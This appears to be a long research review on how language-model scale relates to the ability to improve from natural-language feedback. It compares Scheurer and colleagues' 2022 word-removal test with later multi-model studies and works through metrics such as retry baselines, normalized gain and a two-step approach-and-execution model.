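# Separating the ability to use feedback from general task ability in studies of language-model scale

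## The 2022 result and the three ways to read it

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. People who use these models often reject the first output, explain in ordinary language what is wrong with it, and ask for another version. Researchers have studied this process in experiments where a person or a second model writes the critique. They have repeatedly found that models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is the usual measure of its size) tend to improve more after a critique than models with fewer. In some studies the small models hardly improve at all.

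In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues tested four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 and concluded that only the largest could act on feedback. Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Klissarov, Cook and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 models several rounds of feedback on hard reasoning tasks. The larger models tended to do better than the smaller ones, although every model left many problems unsolved.

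The meaning of the pattern is less clear. A second try can beat the first for reasons unrelated to the critique, and a strict scoring rule can make a modest difference between models look dramatic.

### Attempt, critique, revision

In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026), a student model attempts a problem, such as an olympiad mathematics question, and a program checks the answer. If the answer is right, the episode ends. If not, a teacher model reads the problem and the failed attempt and writes a short critique, under instructions to point out the most important mistake without giving away the answer. The student then uses the critique to try again, up to ten attempts.

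Because a correct answer ends the episode, the score can never fall, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note about their own version of the loop in *Feedback Friction*. A student that ignores every critique but has an independent 10% chance of success on each attempt would solve 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of the problems within ten attempts. Someone who saw only the first and last scores would credit the teacher with a gain of 55 percentage points.

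The remedy is a control run in which the student gets the same number of attempts but is simply asked to correct its solution, with no critique. Cupiał and colleagues run this control alongside the main experiment. Two hypothetical students, each given the same 100 problems, illustrate several measures that follow.

| Measure | Definition | Large student | Small student |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-attempt accuracy (acc@1) | Share of problems solved before any feedback | 60% | 20% |
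| acc@K | Share solved within K attempts, here with critiques | 80% | 44% |
| Retry baseline | Accuracy after the same number of attempts without a critique | 74% | 30% |
| Raw gain | Accuracy after revision minus acc@1 | 20 points | 24 points |
| Headroom | 1 minus the starting accuracy | 40% | 80% |
| Normalized gain | Raw gain divided by headroom | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Feedback-specific gain | Accuracy with feedback minus the retry baseline | 6 points | 14 points |

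The large student scores higher on normalized gain but lower on both raw gain and feedback-specific gain. Which student is better with feedback therefore depends on the measure, and a claim that the ability grows with size may hold on one measure and fail on another.

Feedback use means turning the content of a critique into a better revision, as opposed to improving for other reasons. None of these numbers measures exactly that, though feedback-specific gain comes closest. Base capability is how well a model does the task without feedback, and acc@1 is the usual proxy for it.

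The quality of the feedback also matters, since a student cannot benefit from bad advice. Some researchers therefore use oracle feedback, which the teacher writes with access to the correct answer or solution, so that its quality is close to the best available. Jiang and colleagues do this and mask the final answer wherever the teacher reveals it.

### Deleting insults from a sentence

Scheurer and colleagues wanted to train a model on improved versions of its outputs, not to study model size. In their method, a person criticizes an output, a model revises it, and further training (fine-tuning) teaches the model to produce something like the revision straight away. This only works if the model can follow the critique, so they first checked which models could.

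A script built each test sentence by joining between one and ten offensive words from a fixed list of 25 and adding the phrase "nice person". The prompt listed one, two or three of the offensive words and described an ideal version of the sentence as one that left them out and changed nothing else. The model then had to write that version. With 50 sentences for each number of offensive words, and every possible number of removals up to three, there would be 1,350 items. That total is consistent with the standard errors in the results.

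In Scheurer and colleagues' example, the sentence is "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot". The word to remove is "jerk", and the target is "You are such a nice person and an idiot." They scored by exact match, giving 1 if the whole output equals the target and 0 otherwise.

They ran this on GPT-3 and on InstructGPT, the same models after extra training to follow instructions. A year later the team repeated the test in a longer study, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), which calls the instruction-trained models FeedME. The table gives the percentage of exact matches with standard errors. OpenAI had not disclosed the models' sizes, so the parameter counts are estimates from outside the company.

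| Models | about 350M | 1.3B | 6.7B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2022 | 1.0 ± 0.3 | 1.1 ± 0.3 | 8.7 ± 0.8 | 38.5 ± 1.3 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 2.5 ± 0.4 | 5.4 ± 0.6 | 35.6 ± 1.3 |
| GPT-3, 2023 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.4 | 8.2 ± 0.7 | 38.5 ± 1.3 |
| FeedME, 2023 | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 2.2 ± 0.4 | 6.0 ± 0.6 | 35.8 ± 1.3 |

From the 2022 figures, the team concluded that only the 175B models incorporate feedback to a non-negligible degree, and they used only those models in later experiments. In the 2023 study, they kept the same task, scoring rule and conclusion, and every figure changed by less than a point. They also kept the restriction to 175B models. Hired annotators wrote thousands of critiques of real summaries, and a 175B model produced all the revisions. The word-removal table is therefore the team's only evidence in these two papers about how feedback use varies with model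 size.

This was a sensible way to choose a model for the next experiment, but "only the largest" overstates the finding about scale. In 2022, the 6.7B GPT-3 model scored about eight times as high as the 1.3B model, a gap of about nine standard errors, so something was clearly improving well below 175B. GPT-3's largest gain in points came between 6.7B and 175B, but its largest proportional gain came between 1.3B and 6.7B. Even the largest model failed on more than 60% of the items.

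The InstructGPT row is odd too. At 6.7B and 175B, InstructGPT scored slightly lower than plain GPT-3, even though training a model to follow instructions should help on a test of following a written request. Perhaps the instruction-trained models tidied the sentence in ways that lowered their scores, but that is a guess without the outputs.

### What the test could not separate

In the student-and-teacher procedure, a problem has a correct answer before anyone writes a critique, but in the word-removal task the correct answer depends on the critique. Unless someone names a word, there is no correct choice among seven insults for the model to delete. (The exception is the 150 items where the prompt lists every insult in the sentence, so a general request to clean it up would be enough.) First-attempt accuracy and a retry baseline would therefore be meaningless for this task.

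If a model can hit the target only by reading the critique, then every success is a success at using feedback and there is nothing to subtract. This defense of the design is nearly right about the successes, but it doesn't work for the failures, which make up about 98% or 99% of the results for the two smallest sizes.

To score a point, a model has to identify the words to remove, reproduce the rest of a repetitive sentence exactly, and repair the grammar the same way the script does. An answer that removes the right words but misplaces a comma gets zero. In the example above, deleting only "jerk" leaves "such a, and a nice person, and an idiot", which also gets zero, even though the prompt mentions no other change.

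So the low scores of the small models could reflect poor use of feedback or poor editing, and the test cannot distinguish the two. Asking each model to copy the sentence without removing anything would have been an easy control. If the 1.3B model cannot do that, its 1.1% score is not evidence about its ability to use feedback. Scheurer and colleagues report no such control. They did compare revisions with and without feedback in the summarization part of the 2022 paper, but only at 175B.

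The task also differs from what people ordinarily mean by feedback. The script generated the sentence, so the comment was an editing instruction rather than an explanation of a mistake the model had made.

The result rests on only four model sizes, and they are unevenly spaced. Each of the first two steps multiplies the parameter count by about four or five, and the last multiplies it by 26. Steady improvement across that last gap would look the same as a sudden leap at 20 billion parameters, or at 100 billion. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The word-removal result can seem to fit that definition, but "apparent threshold" is a safer name. It means a model size below which a measured ability looks absent and above which it looks present, and it leaves open whether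 anything changes abruptly inside the models.

A model far smaller than 175B can use feedback, whatever changed between 6.7B and 175B in GPT-3. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023), by an overlapping team, tested a 6.1B model trained to write programs. The researchers took tasks that the model had failed in all 30 attempts and gave it human critiques of its faulty code. At least one of ten revisions then passed the tests on 13.8% of the tasks. When they shuffled the critiques, so that each program was paired with comments on a different one, the figure fell to 4.0%. The model therefore sometimes used what the critiques said, even though it was slightly smaller than the models Scheurer and colleagues had set aside in 2022.

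Newer small models do even better. In experiments by Cupiał and colleagues, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached 11.1% on olympiad mathematics after ten attempts without critiques and 28.3% with critiques from its best teacher. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of feedback, because they picked the best of thirteen teachers after seeing the results, but that selection is unlikely to explain a gap of 17 points.

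The pattern can even reverse. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers and asked two models to improve them, with and without a simulated user's complaint. The complaint raised the smaller model's repair rate from 42.7% to 77.9%, but the larger model's only from 86.3% to 95.6%. The larger model had little left to gain because it fixed most of the errors without the complaint. Any explanation of how model size relates to the use of feedback has to account for both this result and the 2022 one.

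### Three readings and what they predict

The separate-skill reading is what we get if we take the 2022 result more or less at face value. On this reading, using a critique is a separate ability from doing the task, and larger models have more of it.

The base-capability reading is that larger models are simply better at the task and would have improved with any second chance. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) provides a reason to take this reading seriously. Models of various sizes revised their own answers with and without a critique. Both kinds of revision clearly improved the larger models' answers, and neither helped the smaller ones much. If the benefit of revision depends on model size in the same way without a critique, the critique may not explain the improvement.

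The scoring-artefact reading attributes the jump to the scoring rule. Exact match requires every token to be right, so small errors compound and gradual improvement can stay hidden until models are large. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this case with arithmetic problems on the same four sizes of GPT-3. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size.

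An experimenter can make three changes to help distinguish these readings. They can give partial credit, which in the word-removal task might mean checking whether named insults disappear more often than unnamed ones. They can subtract a retry baseline, if the task allows one. They can also vary the quality of the critiques, from a bare notice that the answer is wrong to oracle feedback.

| Reading | Partial credit replaces exact match | Retry baseline subtracted | Critiques improve |
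|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skill | Small models still respond little to what the critique asks for | Larger models keep their advantage | Larger students gain much more, small ones stay nearly flat |
| Base capability | A gap remains, and it matches the gap in plain editing or first attempts | Most of the advantage disappears | Small students catch up as the critique does more of the work |
| Scoring artefact | The jump becomes a steady rise | The jump survives if both scores use exact match | The jump moves to a smaller model size |

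The scoring-artefact reading only partly competes with the other two, because it concerns the shape of the curve, and a smooth rise with size needs an explanation as much as a sudden one does. Someone could accept everything Schaeffer and colleagues found and still believe that feedback use is a separate skill that grows gradually. Rescoring the old outputs would settle whether there was a threshold in 2022, but it would not show which ability was growing.

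Results with better critiques are also hard to interpret, because a critique detailed enough to be easy to use makes the problem itself easier to solve. If a weak student catches up under oracle feedback, it may have become better at using critiques, or the critiques may have contained most of the solution.

The separate-skill and base-capability readings differ most in their predictions for two student models that have the same first-attempt accuracy (acc@1) on the same problems and the same teacher. If base capability alone determines how much a student gains from feedback, and acc@1 measures it well, the two should improve by about the same amount. A large, repeatable difference would be hard to explain without something like a separate skill.

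## The view that using feedback is a skill of its own

Psychologists call it a dissociation when two students start at the same level but improve by different amounts under the same teacher. In a dissociation, two measures vary separately when they should vary together if a single ability lay behind both.

A crossover, where the student that starts with the lower score finishes with the higher one, is even better evidence. If final accuracy depended only on base capability, through a single rule for all models under which more capability never hurts, no student could overtake a more capable one. Such a rule could still reproduce the usual link between size and improvement, with large gains for strong students and none for weak ones. So if first scores measure base capability properly, one solid crossover rules out every rule of this kind. This holds whether we count gains in points or as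 a share of headroom, because changing the units never changes which student is ahead.

Student models that start with equal scores but improve by different amounts after feedback are weaker evidence that using feedback is a separate skill, especially when both start near zero. A test that is far too hard gives 0% both to a model that almost solves the problems and to one that cannot begin them.

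Even a crossover shows only that something besides the first score matters. The cause could be skill at using feedback, but it could also be skill at retrying, or a first score that was too low for some mundane reason.

### Thirteen students and thirteen teachers

Cupiał and colleagues designed their experiment in a way that makes such cases easy to find. They took thirteen open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from four families, with between 1 billion and 120 billion parameters. Every model served as a student and as a teacher, including to itself, which gives 169 pairings on each of four tasks:

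- Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad mathematics problems
- Codeforces, a set of programming contest problems, where a solution has to pass every test
- BBEH Linguini, a set of puzzles about the rules of unfamiliar languages
- ARC-AGI1, a set of grid puzzles in which the student infers a transformation from a few examples

Each task had between 300 and 512 problems. The student got up to ten attempts at each problem, and for each retry it received only the problem, its latest attempt and the critique of that attempt. The teacher was not given the answer, but it received an automatic error report on the programming and grid tasks.

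Students with similar first scores reached very different final scores. On Omni-MATH, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-4B both started at about 11%. With the best teacher for each, the Llama model reached 51.8%, a normalized gain of 0.46, while the Qwen model, with half as many parameters, reached 65.4%, a normalized gain of 0.61.

There are also crossovers, and the main example is between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma4-31B. These are their scores on the first attempt and within ten attempts, again with the best teacher for each.

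| Task | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemma4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 54.7% → 69.7% | 41.8% → 72.9% |
| Codeforces | 68.7% → 86.5% | 57.8% → 93.0% |
| BBEH Linguini | 16.7% → 36.7% | 10.4% → 43.7% |

GPT-OSS-120B starts ahead of Gemma4-31B on all three tasks but finishes behind. This isn't a result of picking the best teacher, since on Codeforces, averaged over all thirteen teachers, GPT-OSS-120B rises from 68.3% to about 81% and Gemma4-31B from 57.5% to 91.1%. On ARC-AGI1, Gemma4-31B starts and stays well ahead, although GPT-OSS-120B gains slightly more.

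Cupiał and colleagues also asked whether the student or the teacher matters more to the gains. Across the 169 pairings, their results table shows that the choice of student accounts for 80% of the variation in gains on Linguini, 83% on Codeforces, 86% on Omni-MATH and 96% on ARC-AGI1. (Their text gives a range of 77.1% to 96.5%, but this small mismatch doesn't affect the conclusion.) The choice of teacher accounts for between 1% and 13%. Because they paired every student with every teacher, the two shares can be added, which leaves at most 8% for a special fit between a particular student and teacher.

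Teachers still matter to an individual student. The gap between a student's best and worst teacher averages 9 to 16 points by the tenth attempt. But Cupiał and colleagues conclude from the overall pattern that improvement depends mainly on the student's ability to turn a diagnosis into a correct next attempt.

### GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an inconsistent ranking

The best-known closed models show a similar split. For *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov and colleagues first tested GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models without extra training. The teacher that wrote the critiques could see the solution, but an automatic check flagged only 0.3% of cases as giving it away. On HardMath2, a set of hard applied mathematics problems, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost the same share on the first attempt, but GPT-5 pulled ahead as the models received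 critiques. GPT-5 also did better on the other three tasks, but HardMath2 is the most informative because the starting scores can't explain the gap.

This comparison has no retry baseline, so GPT-5 might simply be better at second tries. The setup also lets a model act as its own teacher, and if GPT-5 did so, it may have received better critiques.

One result from *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that GPT-5's performance depended more on the content of the feedback than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did. GPT-5 did best when the feedback included suggestions, solving 68% of a set of puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 18%, and it matched that rate when the experimenters saved its progress and prompted it again. But under a different style of prompt, GPT-5 did steadily worse as the feedback became more informative.

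The two models ranked in the opposite order in a much larger test. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave 34 models 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem comes with a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. After a failed attempt, the feedback lists the requirements the answer missed. Over five attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose from 29.5% to 94.7%, while GPT-5's rose from 27.5% to 79.0%.

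GPT-5 is better than Gemini at using critiques of its mathematics but much worse at using a list of missed requirements, which would not be expected if feedback use were one general skill. There may be several skills, each suited to a kind of feedback. GPT-5 may also have run out of tokens, since Lee and colleagues capped the reasoning models at 10,000.

Despite that puzzle, *RefineBench* has some of the most striking available examples of starting scores failing to predict scores after feedback. Claude Opus 4.1 started nearly 9 points below GPT-5 and finished 19 points above it. Four other models all started between 8.1% and 8.5%, but with feedback GPT-4o finished at 70.5%, Qwen2.5-72B at 88.1%, DeepSeek-R1 at 91.4% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 93.3%. Without feedback, the same four models finished between 6.9% and 10.7%, so extra attempts alone barely helped them.

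### What a first score leaves out

The variance analysis is weaker evidence for a separate skill than it looks, because student identity covers everything about the student, including its base capability, its room for improvement and its tendency to ramble. Even if base capability explained every gain, student identity would still account for most of the variation.

The existing regression leaves out acc@1. Adding it wouldn't help, because acc@1 barely changes for a given student and the student labels already account for it. An analyst would have to replace the labels with acc@1 and see how much variation is left. The published results for each student allow a rough version of this test. On Omni-MATH, with the best teacher for each student, a linear fit on acc@1 accounts for about 40% of the variation in gain, and students with higher acc@1 gain less. The remaining 60% could come from a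 separate skill at using feedback, but also from anything else that differs between the thirteen models, which span four families.

Some of the first scores are also hard to believe. On Omni-MATH, Qwen3.5-27B starts at about 13% and the far smaller Gemma4-E4B at about 45%, yet the Qwen model finishes ahead, at 72.5% to 66.4%. The Qwen model also reaches 61.7% when the prompt asks it to revise without giving a critique. Its low first score is more likely to come from the 8,192-token limit that Cupiał and colleagues set for answers on this task than from weak mathematical ability. A model that reasons at length can hit that limit before it states an answer, and it may need less space on its next attempt, when it can see its earlier work.

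The same problem may affect the main example. Gemma4-31B's first score is slightly lower than Gemma4-E4B's on Omni-MATH and only about 3 points higher on Codeforces, which is odd for the largest model in the family. On ARC-AGI1, where the limit was 16,000 tokens, Gemma4-31B beats GPT-OSS-120B from the start. If the tighter limit held Gemma4-31B back elsewhere, it was never the weaker solver, and its apparent overtaking reflects task ability it already had.

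On ARC-AGI1, Gemma4-31B's first-attempt accuracy (acc@1) is about 53% in the main experiment but 10.5% in the control run without critiques. The two runs shouldn't differ until after the first attempt, so something else about the setup must have changed. This makes acc@1 an unreliable measure of what a model can do in this study.

Cupiał and colleagues check for this risk by tracking the gain from the first attempt to the second, because a very large gain can indicate a formatting problem or some other quirk of the first turn. On average, the second attempt accounts for 30% to 58% of the total gain over ten attempts, depending on the task. These figures don't show whether such a quirk is responsible, since good feedback would also help most at the beginning. A more direct reason for caution is that Gemma4-31B overtakes GPT-OSS-120B on Codeforces and Linguini even without critiques. The order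 of the two models depends on critiques only on Omni-MATH.

*RefineBench* has a different weakness. The checklist is hidden from the model on the first attempt, so the score partly reflects how well the model anticipates the grading criteria. Lee and colleagues gave two models the complete checklist without marking which items the answer had missed. One of them, Llama-3.1-70B, rose from 4.7% to 45.0% on its next attempt, compared with 43.2% when the feedback identified the missed items. Learning the requirements was therefore enough to explain the gain on the first revision. By the fifth attempt, however, the model reached 69.7% with the targeted feedback, against 48.2% with the checklist alone.

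So the four models that started near 8% may differ in how well they can write an answer to a known specification. Most people would count this skill as task ability, and a first attempt without the specification can't measure it.

### The defenders' best reply

Someone who believes that using feedback is a separate skill can accept all of this and ask for a better comparison, which would match models on several attempts rather than one. A token limit or formatting quirk that spoils the first attempt should also spoil fresh attempts at the same problem.

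Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) make such a comparison in *Seq@K*. They gave four models five independent attempts at each of 40 programming tasks from the HumanEval Pro benchmark, with no memory of earlier failures. In separate runs, the models got five attempts in sequence. After each failure, they were told either just that the code had failed, or which tests it had failed and what output was expected. The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

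| Model | Five independent attempts | Told only that the code failed | Shown the failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |

Three of the models score within about 3 points of each other on independent attempts, but their scores spread over 52 points when they are shown the failed tests. Gemini 3 Flash ranks last without feedback and second with it. These differences are large even for a sample of only 40 tasks.

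Yen and colleagues also looked beyond programming, at 26 combinations of model and benchmark. The gain from independent retries correlated at −0.08 with the gain from feedback, which they take as a sign of two different capabilities. This correlation is much weaker evidence than the table, because its 95% interval runs from −0.47 to +0.31 and independent retries produced no gain in eleven of the 26 cases, which left little variation to correlate.

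The revisions may be the study's most persuasive evidence. Across the two programming benchmarks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were exact copies of the attempt that had just failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never resubmitted the same code. In one task, the prompt omitted the name of a function that the tests would call, and the feedback revealed it. Sonnet renamed its function and passed on the second attempt. The Qwen model submitted the same code three times. On its fourth attempt, it remarked on the mismatch but blamed a copying error in the problem statement and kept the old name. It then went back to its original code. Yen and colleagues chose this example by a fixed rule, taking the first of the 17 tasks in one set of runs where both models failed at first, Sonnet later passed and the Qwen model never did. They left the task out of the scores above because the prompt was faulty, but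 the example is still relevant because a model that can write a function should be able to rename one.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a mechanism that could produce such behavior. It covers six small models acting as agents that issue commands ("calls") to software tools. Seeing a failed call and its error message made all six more likely to write the same call again. Their most likely output exactly matched the failed call on 19% of items afterwards, up from none. Most of the effect came from the call's presence in the transcript. The models could sometimes interpret the error message, but the tendency to copy was stronger.

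Training can make models worse at revising their answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, rewarded a model for solving problems in one attempt. When the trained model failed a problem five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time in about 70% of cases. They call such models "effective solvers but poor revisers". If solving and revising were the same ability, training one shouldn't damage the other. Defenders of the view can also cite Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), who found in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* that training models to learn from feedback on mathematics made them better at using it on code, and vice versa.

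This reply shows that revising well takes something that neither a first attempt nor a batch of independent attempts can measure. It is less certain that this is the ability to use a critique. A model that doesn't copy its old answer will do better at any revision, with or without advice, and the only advice the models in Liu and colleagues' experiment received was to try again. Sonnet gained 26 points over independent attempts just from learning that its code had failed. It must have found many of the faults itself, and a defender of the base-capability reading would call that debugging, an ordinary part of programming.

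The HumanEval Pro scores are also suspiciously low for models this strong. Yen and colleagues removed 15 of their 100 programming tasks because the prompts left out a function name that the tests used, and they warn that other defects may remain. The models may therefore have learned what the task was from the failed tests, much as models did from the checklist in *RefineBench*. But all four models got this help, and Qwen3 Coder Flash still failed more than half the tasks. Either it used the information poorly or it couldn't write the code even with a clear specification. Testing first attempts again with repaired prompts would show which explanation is right.

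### A distinct skill need not have a threshold

Scheurer and colleagues' 2022 result seemed to support both the claim that feedback use is distinct from base capability and the claim that it appears at a certain model size. Neither claim implies the other, since a distinct skill can grow gradually and ordinary task ability can appear to have a threshold. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov and colleagues treat feedback use as a distinct skill that training can improve. They explicitly reject the idea that it is an emergent property, even though they find that larger Gemini models are better at it.

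The evidence for a threshold is much weaker than the evidence for a distinct skill. Lee and colleagues tested five smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its large R1 model. The models' gains from feedback were as follows.

| Parameters | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over five attempts, in points | 22.2 | 42.1 | 47.4 | 51.4 | 52.8 |

The largest gain comes among the smallest models and the curve then flattens, even though an answer must meet every requirement to earn any credit. The 1.5B model went from 0.5% to 22.7% with feedback and stayed below 1% without it, so Lee and colleagues' claim that smaller models cannot refine their answers even with guidance is too strong.

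In several of the best dissociations, the smaller model makes better use of feedback. Gemma4-31B has about a quarter as many parameters as GPT-OSS-120B (though the latter uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token). In *RefineBench*, Llama-3.1-70B rose from 4.7% to 69.7%, while Llama-3.1-405B rose from 6.1% to 64.9%. If using feedback is a separate skill, it seems to depend heavily on how developers train a model, so there is little reason to expect it to appear at a particular parameter count.

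A small model can still appear to lack any skill at using feedback. Llama-3.1-8B solved none of the puzzles in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, whatever feedback it received. But it improved from 1.4% to 30.1% on *RefineBench*, so the puzzles may just have been too hard for it.

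## The view that larger models are simply better at the task

When a model revises an answer, it has the same grasp of algebra or Python as it had on the first attempt, and it is just as prone to slips. If a critique points out a wrong step in a proof, the model still has to write a correct one. Whatever makes a model's first attempts better should therefore make its revisions better too. Larger models would then gain more from feedback even if all models understood critiques equally well.

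### A two-step model

A hypothetical calculation shows how much this idea could explain. Suppose that to solve a problem, a model must find the right approach, which it does with probability d, and then execute it correctly, which it does with probability e. First-attempt accuracy is then d × e. If perfect feedback supplies the approach and every model understands it equally well, accuracy on the next attempt is e.

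Let every model find the approach 30% of the time (d = 0.3), and let execution improve with size.

| Probability of correct execution (e) | First attempt | After feedback | Raw gain | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (small model) | 1.5% | 5% | 3.5 points | 4% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 20% | 14 points | 15% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 50% | 35 points | 41% |
| 0.8 (large model) | 24% | 80% | 56 points | 74% |

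Both models used feedback perfectly, and both multiplied their accuracy by 3.3. But in a test of 100 problems, the small model would solve only one or two before feedback and about five afterwards. That gain is hard to distinguish from luck, so a tester would naturally but wrongly conclude that small models can't use feedback.

Normalized gain doesn't remove the effect. In this model it equals (1 − d)e / (1 − de), which rises with e. Dividing by headroom treats every unsolved problem as solvable with feedback, but the small model would fail most of them even if it had the right approach.

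A retry baseline doesn't remove the large model's advantage either, at least if a model that misses the approach once will miss it again. With two attempts and no critique, the small model solves 2.9% of the problems and the large one 28.8%. With a critique between attempts, they solve 6.4% and 84.8%. The feedback-specific gains are again 3.5 and 56 points. So the prediction that the large model's advantage mostly disappears after subtracting the baseline holds when the critique adds little beyond a second chance, but not when it supplies something the students lacked.

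Small differences in per-step accuracy can produce a gap in execution as wide as 0.05 against 0.8 over a long solution. A model that gets each step right 86% of the time will complete 20 steps without error about 5% of the time. At 99% per step, it will do so about 82% of the time.

### Approach and execution in real models

In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) measured something close to d and e. They collected 64 solutions to each problem in MATH-500, a set of high-school mathematics problems, from Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. GPT-4.1-mini then checked whether each solution contained all the essential steps and, if it did, whether the model had carried them out correctly. Even the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a valid plan for most problems. Correct execution rose much more steeply with size. Execution was also fragile. On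 one problem, a 1.5B model's chance of success depended heavily on whether it had written "unit" or "block", though the choice didn't affect the mathematics.

These results support the assumption that execution depends on size, but they do not support the value of d. If small models usually find the approach themselves, a teacher who supplies it adds little. Qin and colleagues suspect that planning is much harder in advanced competition problems, the kind Cupiał and colleagues used.

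The experiments in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) come closer to providing a perfect teacher. The researchers supplied the plan and the necessary knowledge, so the models only had to carry out a long series of steps. All the models except two with 4 billion parameters were nearly perfect on the first step, but larger models still kept going correctly for many more steps. The models received no critiques, so skill at using critiques can't explain the difference.

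The weakest assumption is that every model understands the feedback equally well. In *Pay for Hints, Not Answers*, Dong, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave three small Llama models the openings of a 70B model's solutions to grade-school word problems and had the small models finish them. The 1B model gained 33.2 points, the 3B model 16.6 and the 8B model 10.4. The 1B model gained the most because it had the most room to improve, but it closed only about 60% of its gap to the 70B model, while the other two closed roughly 80%. It may have understood the hints less well, or it may have made more mistakes in finishing the solutions. These hints also don't test the hardest part of understanding a critique, which is connecting it to one's own mistake.

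Models of the same size also differ in how much they benefit from extra information. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested a 32B model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The model averaged 63.0% on five tasks, 64.2% when given a plan, and 69.8% when given relevant knowledge. The version without that training benefited from both. The researchers suggest that greater capacity may help a model use added information, in which case the ability to use it would depend on size. But they also found that models without reinforcement learning were very sensitive to the wording of the prompt, so these results are a weak basis for rejecting the assumption.

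### Small models judging their own answers

Earlier evidence comes from research on self-improvement, where a model tries to get better without outside help. In *Mind the Gap* (December 2024), Song, Zhang and colleagues had models write 128 answers to each problem, judge each answer, and keep the ones they rated highly. The gap between checking and generating is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. A positive gap means the model can at least sometimes tell its better answers from its worse ones.

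Song and colleagues report that the smallest models had no positive gap under nearly all methods of checking, despite non-trivial accuracy. The three models they name scored between 11% and 26% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They attribute the result to these models lacking the minimum instruction-following and reasoning ability that self-improvement requires. The models were not given critiques, so this apparent threshold does not reflect skill at using them.

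The detailed GSM8K results are less clear-cut than that summary. Only Qwen-1.5 0.5B has mostly negative gaps. Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B have positive gaps under seven of the eight checking methods, though many are below one point. The gap also does not always grow with ability. With one method, Qwen-2 1.5B gains 5.3 points and the 72B model only 2.4. The relative gap, which adjusts for how much each model still gets wrong, does rise with training compute.

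The divide between larger and smaller models was sharper on 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of them, and selecting among its own answers added 17 points. The 0.5B, 1.5B and 7B models gained essentially nothing. Checking a sudoku grid is easier than filling one in, but it still takes careful reasoning, which the smaller models may not have been capable of. Size alone did not guarantee a gain, since Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B did not improve either.

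In self-improvement, the model has to find its own mistakes and receives no new information. With outside critique, a teacher finds the mistakes, so a student that can't check its own work could still benefit. The models in *Mind the Gap* also only chose among answers they had already written and never revised them. They were base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, so poor instruction-following is no surprise. The study therefore makes it more plausible that weak reasoning can look like an inability to improve, but it doesn't test whether weak reasoning explains poor use of a critique.

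### First scores and gains across many models

If base capability explains gains from feedback, models with higher first scores should gain more, at least on problems hard enough to leave room for improvement. Across the 34 models that Lee and colleagues tested in *RefineBench*, models with higher first scores did tend to gain more, and a linear fit on those scores accounts for about 22% of the variation in gains. But this relationship depends mostly on three models that started below 3%. Without them, first scores account for only about 5% of the variation. A model may need some minimum of base capability before feedback helps much, but above that minimum, its first score is a poor predictor of its gain.

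The two-step model suggests why a straight line might fit badly. Larger models are probably better at both finding the approach and executing it, so feedback gives them less new information. The raw gain is (1 − d)e, which can rise and then fall. For example, if d and e are equal, a model that starts at 4% gains 16 points, one that starts at 25% gains 25, and one that starts at 64% gains 16.

In the programming results from Cupiał and colleagues, with the best teacher for each student, Llama-3.2-1B starts at 1.2% and gains 20.1 points, Qwen3.5-27B starts at 26.3% and gains 60.4, and GPT-OSS-120B starts at 68.7% and gains 17.8. On the language puzzles, the hardest of the four tasks, students with higher first scores tend to gain more, whereas on olympiad mathematics they tend to gain less. The programming and language-puzzle results loosely fit the base-capability view. However, models near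 the top have little left to gain on any view, and some of the first scores are doubtful because of the token limits.

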